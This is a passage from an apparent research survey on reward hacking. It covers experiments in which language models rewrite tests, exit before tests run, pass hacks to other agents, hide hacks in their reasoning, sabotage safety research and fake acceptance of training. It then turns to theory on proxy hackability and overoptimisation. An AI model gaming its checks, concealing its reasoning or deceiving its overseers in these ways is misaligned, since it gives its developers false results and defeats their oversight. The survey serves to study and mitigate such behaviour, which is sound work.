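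Of eight models trained on the proxy by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. Most of the others got better at the puzzle.

They then tried a common preliminary step, in which a model first learns to imitate solutions from a stronger one, here OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the researchers kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after imitating these examples, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training, this model's hacking stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after seeing the bad examples.

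At first glance, each model seems to have learned a narrow habit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, hacked almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, always changed the target.

Results on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, suggest that the models learned something more general than rewriting tests, the hack that training had mostly rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests for each problem, hid the rest, and used an AI judge to look for solutions that copied the visible answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hacking rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

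The AI judge agreed with human reviewers moderately to substantially, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a further experiment makes it likely that rewarding hacks caused much of the rise. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each hack, and with larger penalties the HumanEval rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15%. Even the largest penalty, 0.75, left a hack with a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure earned. These results support the view that the models learned a general strategy within coding, but the researchers didn't test whether the models would also misbehave outside it.

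### Hacks that pass between agents

A learned hack can also affect models that never trained on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models documents describing how a popular testing tool works, including three ways to defeat it. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, without mentioning hacking in the prompt. All four learned to hack during reinforcement learning, using tricks described in the documents. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the ordinary test, and failed a stricter test that the tricks couldn't defeat.

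Two of these models then acted as sources. Fourteen other models received code that a source had written for different problems, then wrote their own code. After ten such examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Sources trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost none of this hacking.

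Nobody retrained the receiving models, so these rates measure imitation rather than a lasting disposition. The trick that spread more was also easy to mistake for good practice, because it sat in a file that looked like ordinary test infrastructure. GPT-5.5 was less resistant after a failure, hacking in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code.

Testing the source models in a different role gives better evidence about what they had learned. They had trained only as coders, but when Hu and colleagues asked them to write plain-language plans for other coders, some of the plans included the tricks. When one source model wrote the plans, the coders hacked between 0.2% and 16% of problems on their single attempt, depending on the coder, compared with none when an untrained version of the same model wrote them. A habit of typing particular lines of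 code wouldn't produce a plan in English, so the source model had learned something it could also express in words.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack would spread along a chain of agents that each copy from the one before. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions, and a small fraction x of them are hacks. The chance of seeing one hack is then about kx. If an agent that sees one hack produces a successful hack with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the problem with probability u, the fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing submissions is about

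x′ = (kθ/u)x

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the fraction grows by a quarter at each step if agents solve 40% of problems, but shrinks by more than a third if they solve 80%. Hard problems are therefore more dangerous, because agents produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. In one set of chains on hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more after the original source had left, and the comments justifying the trick became more frequent and more persuasive. Having a separate model review the code blocked most hacks, but also some genuine solutions.

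### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Two projects from 2025 suggested that the effects could extend well beyond coding. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the models then found new hacks in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in ways unrelated to the examples. But imitation may work differently from reinforcement, since a model trained to copy cheating may also take on other traits of someone who cheats.

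MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about hacks in prompts or documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from real production training. The models learned to use the hacks during this training. They later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to accept their training while planning how to get around it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so correct solutions failed. The prompt hinted at two hacks, exiting before the tests ran or listing the expected answers. They measured misbehaviour as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an AI auditor that ran the model through 101 scenarios, and two came from workplace stories in which the model could harm someone for its own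 benefit.

Misbehaviour rose as the models began to hack, and the five finished runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because honest solutions earn no credit for passing when a problem's tests are wrong, so these runs had little to learn from. A better comparison would use models that changed just as much but understood the hack differently.

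### Permission to hack

For comparison, in some runs of the same study, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The models still learned to hack, but their misbehaviour scores were very close to those of models that never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same thing. Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*. These results are the most important evidence against the idea that hacking necessarily corrupts a model, since similar hacks had very different effects depending on whether the prompt included that sentence.

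Other prompts have different effects. Hu and colleagues trained models under five descriptions of the hacks, ranging from a request to a prohibition. Khalifa and colleagues started from the model that had seen the bad examples, then forbade hacking in some runs and requested it in others.

| Training prompt | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids hacking | Hu and colleagues | Hacking starts later and is rarer, but persists; the model's written reasoning often hides or disguises it |
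| Forbids changing the tests | Khalifa and colleagues | Hacking falls below 20%, but true performance falls to about 40%, or to zero with stricter wording |
| Allows hacking | Jose and Stastny | Hacking persists, with little wider misbehaviour |
| Requests hacking | Khalifa and colleagues | Hacking almost disappears once the request is removed |

Jose and Stastny think that a model's original training text links cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating strengthens the other conduct too. They think a prompt that permits the hack breaks this link because the model is then following instructions. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, suggests instead that the model infers from its training what role it should play. On this account, a model trained to cheat without explanation infers that its role is to be a cheat, while a model given permission infers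 that it is an ordinary assistant doing an unusual task.

A less reassuring possibility is that the model learns to behave badly only when the permitting sentence is present. Researchers usually remove that sentence before testing, so they would not see the misbehaviour even though the model could still produce it. The last row of the table fits this explanation well, since the hacking itself stopped when the request was removed.

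Another experiment by Jose and Stastny helps to compare these explanations. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers then favored hacking, even under hostile questioning. The four runs that followed scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than any of the five runs without the documents. If beliefs about hacking were all that mattered, the documents should have protected the model. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so a separation this complete would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

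They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can overwrite an old one. To test this, they trained the model on other documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, an association it didn't already have. After learning to hack, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. But the first set of documents may instead have failed because permission works by tying misbehaviour to the prompt, and the documents added no sentence to the prompt that could later be removed. Testing the inoculated models with the permission sentence back in the prompt would help decide between the two explanations.

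The protective effect of permission is not fully settled. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and they note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

### Do most hacks stay local?

The opposing view is that models mostly learn a collection of tricks. Several results above fit this view. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always used the same hack on its puzzles, and each model that Hu and colleagues trained came to favour a particular trick. In the studies that found wider misbehaviour, researchers had told the models about the hacks beforehand, which may have taught the models to treat hacking as a single kind of bad conduct. Attempts to reproduce the wider misbehaviour in other open models have had mixed results, and some models have learned to hack frequently while showing almost no other misbehaviour.

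But a local hack is not always visible. Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning their models wrote before submitting a hack. In two of the four models, this reasoning hid or disguised the hack nearly every time, although nothing in training rewarded concealment. Another model, trained under prompts that described the hacks, could still identify the tricks as reward hacking when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. A model's reasoning could easily mislead an engineer who relied on it to find out how far a habit extended.

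### Does a trained system seek reward?

Researchers also dispute whether training could make a system pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He describes a robot that receives a reward, at the press of a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because its past rewards strengthened computations about rubbish. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer clears rubbish.

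Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that want high reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but most people don't make that their main aim. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with reward, such as running to the right in CoinRun.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about words, because an algorithm can search for policies with high reward without the resulting policy having reward as its goal. But the choice of algorithm also matters. Turner's essay is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as GRPO, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would take control of its own reward.

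In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI has since reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or overseen as reinforcement learning went on, which fits his revised view.

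Turner still maintains that the hacking seen so far is not reward-seeking. A model that copies the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do the task, whereas a reward-seeker would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had little inclination to tamper, but weaker evidence about its motives in general, because a reward-seeker could also earn reward by ordinary work. Turner acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for that.

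According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, such a test is difficult because training could favour any of several quite different motives that lead to rewarded behaviour. Its *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to having their behaviour selected. Schemers want something else in the long run and behave well in training to gain influence later. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together happen to score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the best-scoring versions of all three behave the same way during training. A developer therefore can't tell which one it has by collecting more examples of hacks from training.

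### An experiment to separate the accounts

To tell these accounts apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its reward without changing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) takes this general approach. To study reward hacking this way, researchers could train copies of one model on the same loopholes, with prompts that forbid, allow or request the hacks, and train other copies on equally difficult honest tasks. They could then teach half the copies in each group that graders prefer very short programs, and the other half that graders prefer long comments, on tasks where the user has asked for neither.

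| What training left behind | New kind of loophole | New belief about the grader | Task with no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Usually misses it | Little change | Behaves normally |
| Strategy of satisfying the evaluator | Looks for it | Follows the belief | Behaves normally |
| Wider misbehaviour | May exploit it | May not matter | Misbehaves |

A model that followed its belief about the grader might still care about reward only as a sign of good work. Turner's test, in which the model chooses between reward and a finished task, would check this directly. He proposes counting a model as a reward-seeker if it chooses reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after standard training that never told it to maximise reward. He also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal, but this would exclude a model that constantly pursued reward and never had a chance to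 tamper with the signal.

The main difficulty is making sure the model absorbs the new belief. The documents Jose and Stastny used changed what the model said about hacking but didn't protect it from the effects of hacking. A model that ignored a new belief about the grader might not care about reward, or it might never have really absorbed the belief. Researchers could check which is true by asking the model to predict the scores of other models' work, and by offering it a plain reward for acting on the belief in a task where doing so is harmless.

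## Whether a flawed reward must lower true performance

None of the four classifications settles whether a flawed reward must cause failure. Some researchers expect true performance to fall by default once optimisation is strong enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, for example, argues that proxies break down once the model's outputs become unfamiliar. Others think the harm depends on conditions that often aren't met. Four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no overall harm.

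Both sides can draw on Skalse and colleagues, who conclude that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", but also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The two statements are consistent because a reward is hackable if a harmful policy change exists, whether or not training would make it.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

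A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. An unhackable proxy can still score two policies equally when their true rewards differ.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan with a higher proxy score cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

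But the first proxy is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that can act at random could instead clean the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, which earns 0.5 on both rewards on average. This switch raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The general proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If F(s, a) is this visit count, with later visits discounted, then

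J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Each extra visit to a state and action adds the same amount to the return, however many visits came before. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, while the proxy reward is 1 for both. If the agent takes the first action one fewer time and the second two more times, the proxy return rises by 1 and the true return falls by 1.

No agent could make exactly this change, because visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The extra visit can come from a third action that is worth nothing under either reward. If the counts go from (4, 2, 4) to (3, 4, 3), the proxy return rises from 6 to 7 and the true return falls from 4 to 3.

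With several states, the environment's transitions between them further constrain the counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that the possible counts lie in a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The example has one state and three actions, so its space has two dimensions. A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its counts slightly in any direction within this space. Each reward divides these directions into those that raise its return, those that lower it and those that leave it unchanged. Unless two rewards divide them identically, some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Even a tiny shift in that direction has this effect, because shrinking a shift doesn't change which return rises and which falls.

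Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but doubling the true reward also gives an unhackable proxy. The same condition holds if we consider only policies that score within some margin of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because policies in either set can still vary in every direction.

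A higher pass rate can mean worse answers on average, even when an automatic checker never passes a wrong answer. Suppose an excellent answer has a true reward of 1, a barely adequate one 0.4 and a wrong one 0, and the checker gives a proxy reward of 1 to the first two and 0 to the third. A model that is excellent half the time and wrong half the time averages 0.5 on both rewards. A model that is always barely adequate has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of only 0.4.

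### Choosing from a limited set of policies

More encouragingly, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Returns change smoothly, so two policies must have equal returns before their order can reverse. At the first such tie, two policies that once differed have equal returns, but no pair has yet reversed order.

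*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and this case shows why the condition matters. A proxy can only rank the two policies correctly, reverse their order or tie them, so it must be equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant.

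The theorem gives a designer little practical help, because its proof starts from the true reward, which the designer can't write down, and the proxy it produces may differ from that reward by only a single tie. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deployment. They also point out that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is almost always hackable relative to everything else people care about.

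### Leaving things out when resources are limited

These theorems assume almost nothing about the environment, so they can't show that training will do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a much stronger conclusion. In its model, people want more of several attributes, the proxy includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

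"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true value of 16. If it shifts resources evenly towards the two rewarded attributes, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true value of 20. If it continues, it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the true value is only 14.1. The early shifts raise the true value because increasing revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the squared resource, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. By the end, even a large cut in diversity allows only a very small increase in revenue.

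Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited. For any level of true value, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below it, provided that:

- every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough;
- the agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

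The recommender doesn't lose this much, because driving well-being below zero would use up resources under the squared limit instead of freeing them. The first condition can fail too. Suppose the true value is the sum of two attributes, and that sum can't exceed 10. At the limit, each extra unit of one attribute requires giving up one unit of the other, so an agent rewarded for only one of them can push it to any extreme without lowering the total. People's values are rarely like this, since most people would not give up their last hour of sleep for one more hour of entertainment. The third condition is easier to doubt, because developers often stop training early or revise the reward.

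Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how an incomplete proxy can be safe. If the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. It is hard to keep the omitted attributes unchanged when nobody can list them. Another method is to keep updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently bring the most value per unit of resource. In the recommender, the proxy should cover revenue and engagement at first, but the designers should stop or change it when all four attributes reach 5.

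Updating works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful agent might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss from such an agent is to switch it off immediately.

### Judging harm against a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, argues that unhackability is too strict to be useful. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it works for some familiar kind of behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, so it defines hacking relative to a reference policy that behaves this way. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

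This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and gives a clear threshold for harm. But whether a behavior counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. Hiding the clutter counts as hacking if the reference policy half cleans the room, but not if the reference policy does nothing.

Joshua Gans gives a small example of a correlated but hackable proxy in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (January 2026). The model chooses among three outputs, and the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

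| Output | Starting probability | Chance of being acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, 74.3% of outputs are acceptable, and the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As λ approaches zero, the model produces only C, and the share of acceptable outputs falls to 40%.

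The same flawed reward can improve or reduce true performance, depending on the strength of the penalty, λ. As λ decreases, acceptability rises to about 86% near λ = 0.035, then declines, and it falls below its starting level only when λ is under about 0.008. Moderate optimisation mostly replaces B with A because A's reward exceeds B's by 0.14, whereas C's exceeds A's by only 0.02.

### A limit on how much harm training can do

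Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of each state-action pair's new frequency divided by its old one, minus 1. The limit doesn't apply if the new policy visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

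In Gans's example, when λ is 0.05, χ² is about 0.78, and the formula guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 8 percentage points. It actually rises by 11. When the model produces only C, χ² is 49, and the formula allows a fall of up to 37 points. The actual fall is 34.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return during training. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, but small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The √χ² penalty captures this change because it compares the glucose levels that the policies lead to.

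Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings. In the glucose simulation, the true reward was the patient's health. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
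| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every setting, optimising the proxy without a constraint lowered true performance, while optimising it with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy. This is strong evidence against the idea that a flawed reward must lower true performance. However, the table reports the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose it this way. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any improvement over the reference policy is possible.

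Two other projects build on this definition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, the rewards they repair with human feedback aren't hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, so that the policy depends less on any single proxy's errors.

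### Will training find the harmful policy?

People who argue that harm is the default often assume that if some change would raise the proxy reward but do harm, training will find it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* doesn't need this assumption, because it defines reward hacking as the existence of an action that the proxy greatly overrates. Under that definition, the cleaning robot is hacking if it can hide the clutter, even if training never discovers that option. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a reward is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

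Some pairs of policies that make a proxy hackable are irrelevant in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy that did so would have a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward. This would make the proxy hackable, but training would never reach that policy and then abandon it. They suggest that later work weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

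The rarity of a bad output can also protect a system for a while. Suppose output C in Gans's example began with a probability of one in a million. If training drew 100,000 outputs from the starting model, the chance of C appearing at all would be only about 10%. If C never appeared, training would favour A and make the model better. Real training changes the probabilities as it goes, so it might make C even rarer by reinforcing A, or more common if the two share some feature.

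However, a stronger search is more likely to find C. With ten million draws from the same starting model, the chance of producing C at least once is above 99.99%. Similarly, the cleaning robot's reward looked sound only while the robot's search was weak. Skalse and colleagues chose their strict definition partly because nobody can reliably predict which policies modern training will reach.

I find no similar force in the claim that stronger search must do harm, since it also finds better ways to do the task.

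Optimising a flawed reward lowers true performance only if the policies with the highest proxy reward that the search can reach are worse than those it would otherwise have produced. If C's reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, A would have the highest reward, and unlimited optimisation would raise acceptability to 90%.

A flawed reward can also do damage without giving a bad output the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* considers a bad output that is initially more likely than the best one and earns a proxy reward above the model's current average but below the best output's. Training can drift towards the bad output and stall there for a long time. True performance need not fall, but it improves more slowly than it would with an accurate reward.

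### Settling the question for one system

In a small environment, researchers who know the true reward can check every deterministic policy. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million policies, so they can calculate the proxy and true returns of each and look for reversals. With a hundred states there are about 10⁶⁰, so checking every policy is impossible for almost any system of practical interest.

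For a larger system, the designers could choose a reference policy before training and have people carefully judge a sample of its behaviour to estimate the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. After training, they could estimate χ² and apply Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. If the estimates are accurate, a result above zero would mean that the new policy is better than the reference. A result below zero would be inconclusive, and people would have to judge the new policy's behaviour directly. The designers would also need to repeat the test after any substantial increase in optimisation power, because each result applies only to the policy tested.

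The formula offers some protection against exploits that the sample misses. If C had a starting probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly not include it. But √χ² would be about 1,000 for a model that always produced C, so the formula could not be used to certify that model as safe. Heavy-tailed errors weaken this protection, because a few very large errors missing from the sample could make the estimated correlation and standard deviations badly wrong.

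## How true performance changes as optimisation increases

How soon designers should retest a policy during training depends on whether its true performance declines smoothly or suddenly. If the decline is smooth, a few measurements may show roughly where it will start. If it is sudden, a policy could pass a test and then do badly after only slightly more training.

### Curves fitted to a synthetic judge

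Gao and colleagues published the best-known evidence of a smooth decline in 2022. Measuring overoptimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher.

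They then optimised a language model against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, but generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

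With distance d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n. The gain is 1.6 at distance 2, peaks at 2.5 at distance 5, falls back to 1.6 at distance 8 and reaches zero at distance 10. Nobody would see this peak in practice, because distance 5 is a KL divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion answers per prompt. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at distance 2, or about 150 answers.

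The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the two distances aren't comparable, and the larger ratio doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

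"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the decline in true performance, measured by a "gold" reward model, was predictable. The formula for best-of-n sampling, chosen from results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made it possible to estimate the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy. The penalty acted like stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

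If designers divide training into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh judgements for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the gain at distance d rises by βd log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold model is also a reward model, so it may make some of the same errors as the proxies. The experiments also leave out any difference between what human judges choose and what people want.

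### Do larger policies overoptimise more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks often did more harm.

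The difference probably depends on whether the extra size made new exploits possible. Pan and colleagues' networks had to learn to drive or to give insulin during training, and only the larger ones found some of the exploits. Both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write fluent answers of many kinds, so the larger one may have had few new ways to exploit the proxy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra size may only have helped it imitate human examples more accurately, but they compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

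### Later tests of the curves

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the gold-model design with openly available models. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with noisy labels, and tested selection on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to optimise.

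*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. True performance here is the share of correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on a second reward model.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the designers allow, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

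√min(log M, K)

The gain is limited by the smaller of the KL divergence, K, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, log M is 6.4, so raising K from 4 to 6 helps but raising it from 8 to 10 doesn't. Ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 to log M, so designers can usefully allow about 2.3 more KL divergence. More data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

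To test how the gain depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so these results barely distinguish the two. When the labels contained no noise, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies.

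The experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training policies, so the formula remains untested for reinforcement learning. The formula gives an upper limit on how much a designer can gain, but it doesn't describe how far the true score falls afterwards.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true performance can fall as optimisation of the proxy increases. The explanation doesn't depend on reward models. It uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

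Suppose a robot divides ten hours among mopping, tidying and standing idle. The true reward is 2 for each hour of mopping and 1 for each hour of tidying, while the proxy reward is 1 for mopping and 2 for tidying. Both give 0 for idle time. The robot starts by spending some time on each, and training shifts its hours in the feasible direction that increases the proxy return fastest.

| Stage | Mopping | Tidying | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
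|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| No idle time left | 3 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the robot tidies during time it would have spent idle, which increases both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has no idle time left, it can tidy more only by mopping less, and the true return falls.

The possible ways to divide the ten hours form a triangle, with a corner for each activity. In a larger environment, the possible policies form a shape with many flat faces. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, training from inside the shape raises both returns at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. Training usually reaches many faces,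 and with each turn the proxy return rises more slowly for the same amount of movement. Karwowski and colleagues show that this slowing makes a fall in the true return more likely.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This percentage is a poor guide to real systems, because designers don't choose their rewards at random, but the experiments show that a fall is common, though not inevitable.

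### When to stop, and what it costs

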